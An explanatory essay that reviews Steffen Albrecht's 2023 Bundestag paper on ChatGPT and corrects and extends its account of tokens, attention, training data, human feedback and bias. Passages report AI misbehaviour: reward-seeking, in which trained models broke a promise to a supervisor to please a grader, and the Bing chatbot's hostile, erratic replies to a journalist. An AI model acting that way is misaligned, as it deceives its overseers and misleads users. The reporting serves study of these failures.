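# How Steffen Albrecht's 2023 Bundestag paper on ChatGPT explains large language models

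## Why the Bundestag asked for the paper and how it was written

On 21 April 2023, a committee of the German parliament, the Bundestag, published Steffen Albrecht's background paper *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* ("ChatGPT and other computer models for language processing"). ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that people converse with in writing, which the US company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. Two of the paper's seven chapters cover how companies build and train such models, what the models can do and where they fail.

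Albrecht works at the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung, or TAB). Technology assessment is research into how a technology may affect people, the economy and the environment, meant to inform lawmakers early enough for them to act. TAB's other subjects in 2023 included internet voting, sustainable cooling and viruses that kill bacteria. The Bundestag set up the office in 1990 for a three-year trial, under a contract with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, and decided in 1993 to make it permanent, according to TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag*. The same institute still runs the office under a newer name, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). Two partner organisations joined it in 2013.

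Members of parliament steer TAB's work but do not write its reports. According to TAB's 2023 annual report, each parliamentary group sends one member to a panel of rapporteurs, which usually meets once a month and works by consensus. The panel prepares the Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment's decisions on which studies TAB undertakes, which outside experts receive contracts, and whether to accept the final report.

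### From commission to committee session

The committee had reason to hurry because ChatGPT was spreading quickly. It gained a million registered users in five days, and by 2 February 2023 news media were reporting 100 million active users a month. Politicians were already trying it out in public, and Albrecht lists speeches in the European Parliament and in the state parliaments of Baden-Württemberg, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg that were written with ChatGPT, the earliest on 15 December 2022. ChatGPT was also used in preparing an official reply to a written question from Nicole Gohlke, a member of the Bundestag, though its use became known only afterwards.

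On 10 February 2023 the committee commissioned TAB to examine ChatGPT and comparable models and to analyse their effects "in technical, social and ethical terms", with a special focus on schools, universities and vocational training (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023). TAB had two months for the work, which it attached to an existing project on artificial intelligence in education.

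The federal government could not supply the answers itself. In *Zum Textgenerator ChatGPT des Unternehmens Open AI*, its reply of 9 March 2023 to questions from the AfD parliamentary group, the government said that several agencies, including the Federal Office for Information Security, had tested the chatbot. It added that the available scientific information did not yet allow a conclusive assessment of the chatbot's opportunities and risks.

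Albrecht stopped gathering information on 24 March, six weeks after the paper was commissioned, and added later material only in exceptional cases. OpenAI had released GPT-4, the successor to the models behind ChatGPT, on 14 March, which left him ten days to take account of it. OpenAI had also withheld the model's technical details.

Five days after publication, on 26 April, the committee discussed the paper in a public session. It had named its guests in the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 44. Sitzung* (2023), the agenda for the day. Besides Albrecht there were six:

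- Dirk Engling of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association
- Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt
- Tina Klüwer of the KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry association
- Rasmus Rothe, also of the KI Bundesverband
- Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg
- Doris Weßels of the Kiel University of Applied Sciences

Some of them sent the committee short written accounts of their own. Klüwer (2023), in *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, began by observing that "artificial intelligence" is a collective term for methods that have changed repeatedly over the decades. Rothe, in *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, argued that language models had been powerful for some time and that the chat interface had merely brought them to a mass public. Albrecht largely agreed with this, but Rothe expected exponential improvement, whereas Albrecht doubted that making the models still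 larger would justify the resources required.

TAB counted 8,862 downloads of the paper in 2023, more than for any of its other publications that year. The speed of the work also encouraged the office to introduce TA-Kompakt, a short format for urgent topics.

### Sources and method

A normal TAB study takes longer and draws on commissioned expertise. For a project on forecasting crises, which the office also completed in 2023, the researchers evaluated four outside expert reports and the results of a public hearing. Albrecht had no time to commission expert reports. He relied mainly on a literature search, attended events on ChatGPT, and held two online workshops. The first, with ITAS staff, was on 1 February, nine days before the committee formally commissioned the paper. The second, with colleagues from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, was on 15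 March, the day after GPT-4 came out. Both groups were specialists in technology assessment. Albrecht's description of the method does not mention anyone assigned to check the technical chapters with the knowledge of someone who builds language models.

Albrecht also relied more on online media and social networks than TAB usually does, because there was still little research on ChatGPT outside technical questions. He compares the procedure to crowdsourcing and writes that collecting knowledge, experience and critical questions quickly took priority over established scientific evidence.

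The technical claims therefore vary in reliability. To describe the design of the models, Albrecht could draw on existing research, including the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer (the network design behind the GPT models) and OpenAI's own publications on GPT-3, its 2020 model. His claims about design are as reliable as the research they summarise, and readers can check them against it. A weakness is that much of the information about OpenAI's models comes from the company itself. OpenAI did not publish details of GPT-4's parameters, layers and training data, so Albrecht's table of eleven large models has question marks for those entries.

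Albrecht's evidence on how ChatGPT behaves in practice comes largely from preprints, journalists' experiments and blog posts, all produced within about four months of the chatbot's release. People post a chatbot's blunders more readily than its routine successes, so these sources are useful for finding failures but don't reliably show how often they occur. OpenAI was also changing ChatGPT while people were testing it. Albrecht reports that ChatGPT answered "10 kg of iron" when asked whether ten kilograms of iron or of feathers weigh more. In a footnote he adds that OpenAI had since updated the system's mathematical abilities, and that he could not check within the study whether the update had helped.

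Even a simple figure in the paper can be uncertain. Albrecht writes in the main text that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, but a footnote gives other estimates from about 189 to 1,404 megawatt-hours. The highest comes from a conference talk, for which he cites a Twitter post. He does at least show the range, and he opens the chapter on strengths and limits by calling the findings provisional and an orientation for further research, which is a reasonable way to treat them.

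### Aim and scope

TAB reports commonly end with options for political action. Because the technology was so young, Albrecht set himself the smaller task of identifying questions to guide parliament and the public as they continued to observe language models. *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), TAB's notice announcing the paper, adds that such questions should help keep the development and use of these systems in line with society's values and goals. Albrecht also wanted to offer some distance from the excitement. He writes that hype draws attention to a technology and starts public debates, but often rests on inflated expectations and ends in disappointment, as had recently happened with voice assistants such as Alexa. It can also distract from the conditions under which companies develop a technology.

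As commissioned, the paper focuses on the free version of ChatGPT that anyone could use through OpenAI's website, and gives less attention to GPT-4 and related models. In spring 2023 the free version ran on a family of models called GPT-3.5, while paying subscribers already had access to GPT-4. So when Albrecht writes that ChatGPT gets something wrong, he usually means the older, weaker system. He also notes that OpenAI tended to replace versions without announcing it.

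The technical account fills about thirty pages. Chapter 2 covers, in order, the network, the best-known models, the training data, the training itself, safety measures, the user interface, hardware and the business side, including Microsoft's investments in OpenAI. Albrecht treats all of this as "technical foundations", which makes sense because part of ChatGPT's success came from features around the model, such as an input box that anybody could use. Chapter 3 covers strengths (editing texts, producing new ones, interpreting instructions and holding a dialogue) and then, at greater length, weaknesses. These include conversations that go off course, invented facts, biased training data and the difficulty of explaining why a model gives a particular answer. The chapter ends with three developments visible in early 2023: models that handle images and sound as well as text, links between models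 and other software, and smaller models that need less energy.

Albrecht explains large language models in prose, without formulas. Where he can, he compares numbers to familiar quantities. He equates the electricity used to train GPT-3 with the yearly consumption of 400 average German households, and the longest text GPT-4 could take in with a fairly long scientific article. To explain a language model's basic task, he uses the common comparison with smartphone autocomplete, which suggests how a half-typed message might continue. The comparison fits the first phase of training, to which he applies it, because the model learns to continue texts in that phase. It does little to explain the second phase, in which human feedback shapes the replies.

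To explain the inner workings of ChatGPT, Albrecht relies on a long explainer published in early 2023 by Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and computer scientist who developed Mathematica. Albrecht recommends it in a footnote as very detailed and easy to follow. He cites it in five places across the two chapters, and it is his only source for the paragraph on how a neural network computes its output. This was a sensible choice for a lay audience, but the core of the explanation therefore reached parliament as a summary of someone else's popular account. Wolfram also had a product connected with ChatGPT, an add-on that passes users' questions to his search engine Wolfram Alpha. Albrecht describes the add-on in chapter 3.

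### The basic terms

Albrecht describes a neural network as a set of nodes arranged in several layers. Each node is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, calculates a result and passes it to the next layer. The idea goes back to the 1940s and was inspired by biology. The developers decide which functions to use and how to connect the nodes.

A language model's parameters are numbers inside its network that determine how strongly each input counts in a calculation. Training adjusts them automatically, step by step, until the results improve. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, a measure of the model's size. Because a network can only calculate with numbers, software first cuts any text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or groups of characters, and converts each into numerical form. Albrecht equates 4,096 tokens with about 3,000 words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300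 billion tokens of text.

The text that a user types in is called the prompt. It may be a question, an instruction or a long document with a request attached. Before the model receives any prompts, developers train it by feeding texts through the network and adjusting its parameters. The network then uses these parameters to calculate a reply to each prompt, without changing them. A conversation with ChatGPT in 2023 therefore did not immediately change the model, although OpenAI reserved the right to use such conversations for later improvements.

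The members of the AfD group who questioned the government in early 2023 had encountered this division themselves. They asked ChatGPT about Annie Ernaux's Nobel Prize in Literature and the death of Pope Benedict XVI, both events of late 2022. It could not answer properly because its training texts ended in September 2021 and it had no internet access.

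## How the paper explains the network and the way it produces text

Albrecht describes text production as a cycle. In each run, the prompt passes through the layers of the network as numbers, and a single word comes out. The network repeats this process until it has produced a sentence or a whole answer.

This is broadly right, except that each run produces a token, which may be only part of a word. The network might need three runs to write "Bundestag" ("Bund", "est", "ag"). The description also leaves out the last step of each run. The final layer outputs a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, not yet a word. OpenAI's models produce more than 100,000 scores per run, according to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

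A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The scores, called logits, are therefore the logarithms of the probabilities plus a constant that is the same for all tokens, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

Suppose the prompt is "The Bundestag meets in" and only three tokens are in the running: "Berlin" with a score of 4, "the" with 2 and "Bonn" with 1. Raising e to these scores gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. "Berlin" therefore has a probability of 84%, "the" 11% and "Bonn" 4%. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and sends the longer text through the network again. With invented probabilities, the whole loop looks like this:

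| Run | Text going in | Likeliest next tokens | Token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Bundestag meets in | "Berlin" 84%, "the" 11%, "Bonn" 4% | "Berlin" |
| 2 | The Bundestag meets in Berlin | full stop 61%, comma 18%, "and" 9% | full stop |
| 3 | The Bundestag meets in Berlin. | end of reply 72%, "The" 10%, "It" 6% | end of reply |

Chatbots usually draw the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Albrecht mentions this only in his section on the user interface, where he describes an OpenAI test page that lets users set the degree of randomness. The usual setting for this is the temperature, a number by which the software divides all scores before the softmax step. At a temperature of 2, the chance of "Bonn" in the example rises from 4% to 14%. Once "Bonn" is in the text, the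 network cannot delete it, and every later run continues a sentence about Bonn.

Two of the experts at the committee's session in April 2023 also explained how ChatGPT produces text. Klüwer wrote that it uses the most obvious next word in the current context, which is true only when the software always picks the most probable word. Rothe wrote, more accurately, that the model calculates the probability of the next word from patterns it has learned. He counted "some factual knowledge" among those patterns, while Klüwer wrote that ChatGPT has no explicit knowledge of the world. Both can be right, because a model stores any facts it has learned in its parameters, not in a database that someone could look through.

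### Attention

Albrecht gives the attention step more weight than any other part of the network's design. Earlier language networks processed text in sequence, whereas a transformer can process a whole sentence or paragraph at once and link words that are far apart, which helps it recognise patterns in language. The transformer also makes better use of data centres, because graphics processors can do many of the calculations in parallel.

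Albrecht's source, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), supports this. In older recurrent networks, each step has to wait for the one before, and information from a word a hundred places back has to pass through a hundred steps. An attention layer connects any two positions directly. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. On a standard English-to-German translation test, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems, and the training took a fraction of the computation.

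Albrecht's wording could still mislead a reader on two points. First, attention is older than the transformer. Researchers had mostly added it to recurrent networks, and the 2017 design was new because it dropped the recurrent part and relied on attention alone. Second, a transformer can process a text "at once" only if the text already exists. During training the full text is available, so the network can predict every token in parallel, with a mask that keeps each position from drawing on the tokens after it. When the model answers a user, it can read the whole prompt at once but has to write the reply token by token.

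Albrecht does not mention that attention, which takes in all words together, does not account for their order on its own. It would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding numbers that encode each token's position to the numbers that represent the token.

### A worked example

Albrecht leaves out the calculation itself, which takes one line:

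Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Every token enters the layer as a vector, a list of numbers. The layer multiplies this vector by three tables of parameters to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Comparing one token's query with another token's key shows how relevant the second token is to the first. The second token's value holds the information it contributes. In the formula, Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked together, and d is the length of a query or key.

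In the phrase "the river bank", the word "bank" could also mean a financial institution. In this invented example, d is 4 and the query for "bank" is (2, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the query and each key number by number and adding the results gives their match. Each value has two numbers, which here stand for landscape and finance, in that order.

| Token | Key | Match with the query | Divided by √4 | Weight after softmax | Value |
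|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 9% | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 67% | (4, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 24% | (1, 1) |

The result for "bank" is the weighted sum of the values: 67% of (4, 0) plus 24% of (1, 1), or about (2.9, 0.2). "Bank" was evenly split between landscape and finance before this step, but its numbers now lean heavily towards landscape. If "savings" replaced "river", with the same key but a value of (0, 4), the result would be about (0.2, 2.9). In a real model, training determines all the numbers, and they are not labelled "landscape" or "finance".

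Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, "river" would get 87% in the example. Real vectors are much longer, so the matches can grow large enough that one token gets nearly all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training barely adjusts the parameters when this happens.

Each layer runs several such calculations, called heads, side by side, so that each can pick up different relations between words. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and GPT-3 has 96. After attention, each token's numbers pass separately through a small network of nodes. The next layer repeats both steps. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's numbers by one more table of parameters to get the scores for the next token.

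### The 175 billion parameters

The figures for GPT-3 in Albrecht's table of large models, including the count of 96 layers, match those in OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020).

In the paper's summary, Albrecht gives figures of 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for the model behind ChatGPT. But in section 2.1 he attributes them to GPT-3, not to the later GPT-3.5 models that ChatGPT used. OpenAI had not given the size of the model behind ChatGPT, but a member of parliament who read only the summary would have thought it was known precisely.

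The count of 300 billion tokens cannot cover all of ChatGPT's training text, even on the paper's own evidence. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, but Albrecht says ChatGPT's training texts run to September 2021, so OpenAI must have added later text.

The parameter count is harder to judge because OpenAI seems never to have published one for GPT-3.5. For early members of the family, 175 billion was a reasonable guess, since they had names such as text-davinci-003, after Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. *Opportunities for Retrieval and Tool Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Facilities* (2023) also states the figure as fact, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version that OpenAI offered to developers. Albrecht (2024), in *ChatGPT als doppelte Herausforderung für die Wissenschaft*, a book chapter on what ChatGPT means for research, turns the slip in the summary into a plain statement, attributing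 both figures directly to GPT-3.5 without citing a source at that point.

The best outside evidence points to a much smaller model, at least for a later version. Finlayson and colleagues measured gpt-3.5-turbo using the last step of each run, in which the model computes about 100,000 scores from one much shorter vector. Every set of scores is therefore a combination of a limited number of basic patterns, which cannot exceed the length of the vector. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities and found that the number of patterns levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. Because errors in the data can only raise the count, and developers usually choose powers of two, the researchers settled on a length of 4,096.

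Most known models with vectors of that length have around 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's figures for GPT-3 fit this. Of the eight sizes that Brown and colleagues trained, the one with vectors of 4,096 numbers has 6.7 billion parameters, while the full model uses vectors of 12,288 numbers. Finlayson and colleagues add that gpt-3.5-turbo could be much larger if it is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into parts of which only some work on any given token. They also tested the model in February 2024, and OpenAI may well have replaced the original with a cheaper one by then. Their result is therefore a good reason not to repeat the 175 billion figure as a property of GPT-3.5 in general, though it does not show that the ChatGPT of November 2022 was small.

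Mixtures of experts also make the parameter counts in Albrecht's table harder to compare. He describes Google's GLaM, one such model, as several smaller networks joined together. GLaM uses only some of its parameters for each token, whereas GPT-3 uses all of them, so their totals are not directly comparable. The total still matters for what a model can store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity and found that the total number of parameters predicted the scores of mixtures of experts better than the number used for each token.

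Li devised the test because the leading developers of closed models do not disclose parameter counts. Li estimates the size of these models by comparing their results with those of models of known size. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. A table like Albrecht's would therefore still need question marks or very wide ranges for many of the best-known models.

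### Context windows and long conversations

A model's parameters do not change during a conversation, so the only record of what has been said is the text itself. The chatbot software therefore sends the earlier exchanges through the network again with each new prompt. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, limits how much of the conversation it can use. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. Albrecht gives 4,096 for ChatGPT and up to 32,768 for GPT-4.

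Long windows take a lot of computation because attention compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A window of 4,096 tokens allows for up to 16.8 million pairs in each head. A window of 32,768 tokens is eight times as long and allows for up to about 1.07 billion pairs, 64 times as many.

Albrecht called GPT-4's input limit "very generous", but in a 2024 chapter he reported that, as of October 2023, current systems could take in up to 75,000 words, more than three times as much. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, accepts about a million tokens.

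A longer context window lets the model use more of a conversation, including anything that has gone wrong in it. Albrecht uses this to explain an incident from February 2023, when Kevin Roose, a journalist at the New York Times, had a long conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, which ran on GPT-4. Roose asked questions meant to make the chatbot reflect on its feelings and wishes. It wrote about destructive acts it might carry out, insulted him, discussed Microsoft employees who were apparently fictitious, and finally declared its love for him, with many emojis.

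Albrecht names the journalist's manipulative prompts as one cause and what he calls path dependence as the other. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model calculates the next one, so a slightly odd reply makes further odd replies more likely, and small deviations can multiply over many turns. This is the same problem as in the first example, "Bonn", on a larger scale.

A chatbot is more likely to go off course at some point in a longer conversation. If each reply had a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such reply would be 10% after five turns, 26% after 15 and 64% after 50. With path dependence, one lapse also raises the chance of the next. Microsoft limited Bing conversations to five turns at first and later to 15, and Google also allowed only short exchanges with its chatbot Bard.

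The explanation follows from the way the loop works and is probably right, if incomplete, but the evidence for it is thin. Roose's conversation was long, and he was also steering it towards strange replies, so it does not show how much each cause contributed. Albrecht takes the caps as a further sign that length was the problem, but a cap would also help if the problem were persistent users, since it gives them fewer attempts. In his 2024 chapter, he presents drift in long conversations as a general tendency of the models, and the source he cites is again Roose's conversation.

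### The black box

Albrecht calls language models a black box. Experts understand how the systems are built, he writes, but cannot explain their behaviour scientifically, let alone predict it. They develop the models largely by trial and error. He attributes this to the lack of a theory of the transformer and to the networks being non-linear, meaning that a change in the input does not lead to a proportional change in the output. As a result, developers find it hard to correct unwanted behaviour.

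Anyone who has a model's parameters can follow every multiplication, as in the "river bank" example. But there is no account of what billions of such steps amount to, or why they make one reply more likely than another. Interpretability researchers try to provide one by studying the numbers inside a network.

Researchers had begun to work out how these models function before Albrecht wrote. Vaswani and colleagues found in 2017 that individual attention heads performed different tasks, many apparently related to sentence structure. Li summarises later results on the small networks that follow attention in each layer. Geva and colleagues showed in 2021 that these networks work as a kind of memory, in which certain patterns in the text call up stored associations. In 2022 Meng and colleagues located individual facts in a model and changed them. Albrecht also reports the view, from a 2018 source,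 that nobody can use orderly scientific procedures to trace how a model's results arise, which was already too sweeping by April 2023.

Li describes two regularities from research published in 2025. Hong and colleagues found that stronger models develop more specialised groups of parameters for storing facts, and Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Results like these describe where and how much a model stores, but they do not explain why it gives a particular answer to a new question, which was Albrecht's main point.

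## How the paper explains training data, pretraining and human feedback

Albrecht divides training, which sets the model's parameters, into two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue texts, and in fine-tuning, people's example answers and judgements shape its replies. He mistakenly writes that GPT-3 went through both. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning out of GPT-3 because they wanted to see how well one model could handle many tasks from the prompt alone. OpenAI added fine-tuning for later models, including ChatGPT.

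### Learning from unlabelled text

Pretraining needs no labels because every text contains its own answers. The network reads the start of a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. The training software then checks which token really comes next and calculates a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the token that comes next)

In the earlier example, the network gave "Berlin" a probability of 84% and "Bonn" 4%. The loss is 0.17 if the passage continues with "Berlin" and 3.2 if it continues with "Bonn". The software then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

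Albrecht explains why pretraining on unlabelled text was a breakthrough. Labelled data is scarce and expensive, and as late as 2009 researchers considered building a large database of labelled pictures for image recognition a rather exotic idea. Raw text was plentiful by the time the transformer could process it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still regards pretraining as the source of modern models' intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes it as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and says that most other methods merely harness the result.

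### Where the text came from

Albrecht lists four sources of training data: a specially prepared set of pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), pages that people had linked to in forums such as Reddit, digitised books, and Wikipedia. OpenAI cut the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled texts it considered good and removing near-duplicates. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), it used pages linked on Reddit only if the link had earned at least three "karma" points from other users, a rough sign that people found it interesting or useful. OpenAI had not released either of its two book collections when *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) described them, so outsiders could not inspect the books.

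Albrecht then claims that all sources were treated as basically equal. The sampling table in Brown and colleagues, on the very page he cites for the list of sources, contradicts this:

| Source | Average times each token was seen | Tokens available | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (English) | 3.4 | 3 billion | 3% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 2.9 | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 1.9 | 12 billion | 8% |
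| Common Crawl (filtered) | 0.44 | 410 billion | 60% |
| Books2 | 0.43 | 55 billion | 8% |

OpenAI trained the network on each Wikipedia token about 7.7 times as often as on each Common Crawl token (3.4 ÷ 0.44). If OpenAI had sampled in proportion to size, Wikipedia would have made up 0.6% of the mix and Common Crawl 82%. Brown and colleagues chose the sampling weights so that the model would train more often on text they considered better.

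In the same sentence, Albrecht adds that nobody classified the sources as reliable or correct. He is right, and this matters more for understanding the model's mistakes than the weights given to the sources, which only change how often a passage comes up. During pretraining, an error in a Wikipedia article counts as the right continuation just as a correct sentence does, and the network is trained on it 3.4 times on average.

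The list also describes GPT-3's training text, although Albrecht presents it as ChatGPT's. AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on a mix of ordinary text and program code from before October 2021. Code may have been a large part of that mix. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates its share at 62.6%, based on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. This estimate is for the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer, which may have had a different mix from the model's training text. Albrecht later mentions, in his chapter on strengths, that the newer models had special training on code.

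Albrecht also writes that pretraining was completed in September 2021, so that only data up to then could be included. That was the date of the newest data, but OpenAI (2022) says in its announcement of ChatGPT that the underlying GPT-3.5 model finished training several months later, in early 2022. A model is therefore already out of date when its training ends. In his chapter on limits, Albrecht correctly says only that the training material ran to September 2021.

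### How people's judgements shaped the replies

Albrecht describes fine-tuning accurately but in only a few sentences. He explains that people supplied example answers, human coders compared several answers proposed by the system, and a model built from these judgements then helped to train the chatbot. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the details for InstructGPT, a slightly older model related to ChatGPT. OpenAI used the same methods for ChatGPT, except that its trainers also wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

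For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test. The work had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors had made up.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked answers written by the model. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
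3. The model from the first step wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored them, and the training software adjusted the writing model's parameters to raise the scores.

The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. The reward model learns to give scores whose differences predict these comparisons:

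probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer A. In practice, the labellers agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, so even a perfect reward model would often mispredict an individual labeller's choice.

Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the writing model could learn to produce odd texts that it happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

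adjusted score = score − β × ln(probability of the answer now ÷ its probability after step 1)

β is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. An answer loses points if it has become much likelier than it was after the imitation step, which keeps the model close to the human examples. The researchers also mixed some pretraining text back in, because the model had become worse at certain standard tests, such as translation from French.

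The labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not just adapted to the tastes of its own trainers. This supports Albrecht's view that fine-tuning was essential to ChatGPT's success. But the experiment measured what a small group of contractors liked, and Ouyang and colleagues write that their method does not align a model with "human values" in any broader sense.

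Albrecht calls the whole procedure a form of supervised learning, in which a model learns from correct answers that people provide. That description fits the first two steps, where people provide the examples and rankings, but not the third, reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and learns only how well each one scored. The difference matters because a model can raise its score in ways nobody intended. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

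### Learning to please the grader

Albrecht lists human feedback among ChatGPT's safety measures. Later research has found that reinforcement learning can also create a safety problem, because a model may learn to optimize for the grader's verdict more than for what its developers want. This problem is hard to detect as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding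 task that required choosing between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

A version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, a difference of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to side with the grader more, while their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less.

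This is good evidence that the tendency can grow during reinforcement learning, but not that ChatGPT had it in 2022. The study used automatic programs as graders, while ChatGPT's reward model imitated human raters, and OpenAI gives its released models safety training that the versions in the study lacked. Albrecht could not have known the result, but it weakens the case for treating feedback training as a safeguard in itself.

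### Conduct rules and hidden labour

Albrecht reports five rules for ChatGPT's conversations, which he attributes to one of its developers. The system should:

- ask for clarification if a user's input is unclear
- make clear that the user is communicating with an AI system
- not take on an identity that it does not have
- not claim abilities that it does not have
- refuse tasks that it is not supposed to do

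ChatGPT learned these rules unevenly. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that ChatGPT usually guessed what a user meant when it should have asked. The chatbot also stated too often that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. Users soon found ways around the rules.

OpenAI also built a separate model to check ChatGPT's output for hate speech, glorification of violence and similar content. Albrecht writes that OpenAI apparently used a contractor to find workers to train this model, some of them in Kenya, who were paid very little for work that was sometimes psychologically very distressing. OpenAI also relied on workers in many countries for fine-tuning. Albrecht is right to include this labour in a technical chapter, because although pretraining needs no human labels, people had to read and judge texts to shape how ChatGPT responds to users and to train its content filter.

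### Old data, English and bias

ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021 partly because pretraining takes too long for developers to repeat it after every new event. Albrecht also raises the concern, without giving data, that a model that learns from past texts may have a conservative influence, because users who adopt its outlook could lose sight of new ways of thinking.

He also notes that the models work less well in languages other than English, because English dominates the training text. Newer models can still improve greatly in other languages, even if English remains their strongest. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 26 other languages, and in 24 of them it did better than its predecessor had done in English. English dominated both phases of training. Over 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was English, and *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that only 3.2% of the data for GPT-3.5 was in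 other languages. The estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is 39%. That includes 1.8% for German, less than for French, Russian, Spanish, Portuguese or Dutch.

Bias is harder to trace. Albrecht cites a 2022 study by Venkit and colleagues, who found implicit prejudice against people with disabilities in two early transformer models, BERT and GPT-2. For ChatGPT, he cites a 2023 study by Hartmann and colleagues, who had the chatbot answer questions from the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that compares German voters' views with the parties' positions. They concluded that its answers showed a pro-environmental, left-liberal attitude. Rozado found something similar using political orientation tests from English-speaking countries.

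Albrecht says nobody could yet tell whether this political lean came from the training texts or from fine-tuning and the safety measures. Both are plausible, because the texts over-represent people who write a lot online and the fine-tuning reflects the judgements of a small group of labellers. To find out, researchers would need to ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues did make a before-and-after comparison on two standard tests of gender and social stereotypes, and found that human feedback brought no significant improvement over GPT-3. Those tests do not measure political lean.

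### Whether larger models are worth the cost

Albrecht doubts that enlarging language models to their technical or financial limits would bring enough progress to justify the resources. He takes this argument from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. His main figure for the resources is an uncertain estimate that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours.

Albrecht's own comparisons show that the energy used in training depends on much more than a model's size. BLOOM, developed by volunteer researchers, has almost as many parameters as GPT-3 but took only 433 megawatt-hours to train. Google's GLaM took 456 megawatt-hours and achieved better results than GPT-3. Even Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, took 1,066 megawatt-hours, less than GPT-3.

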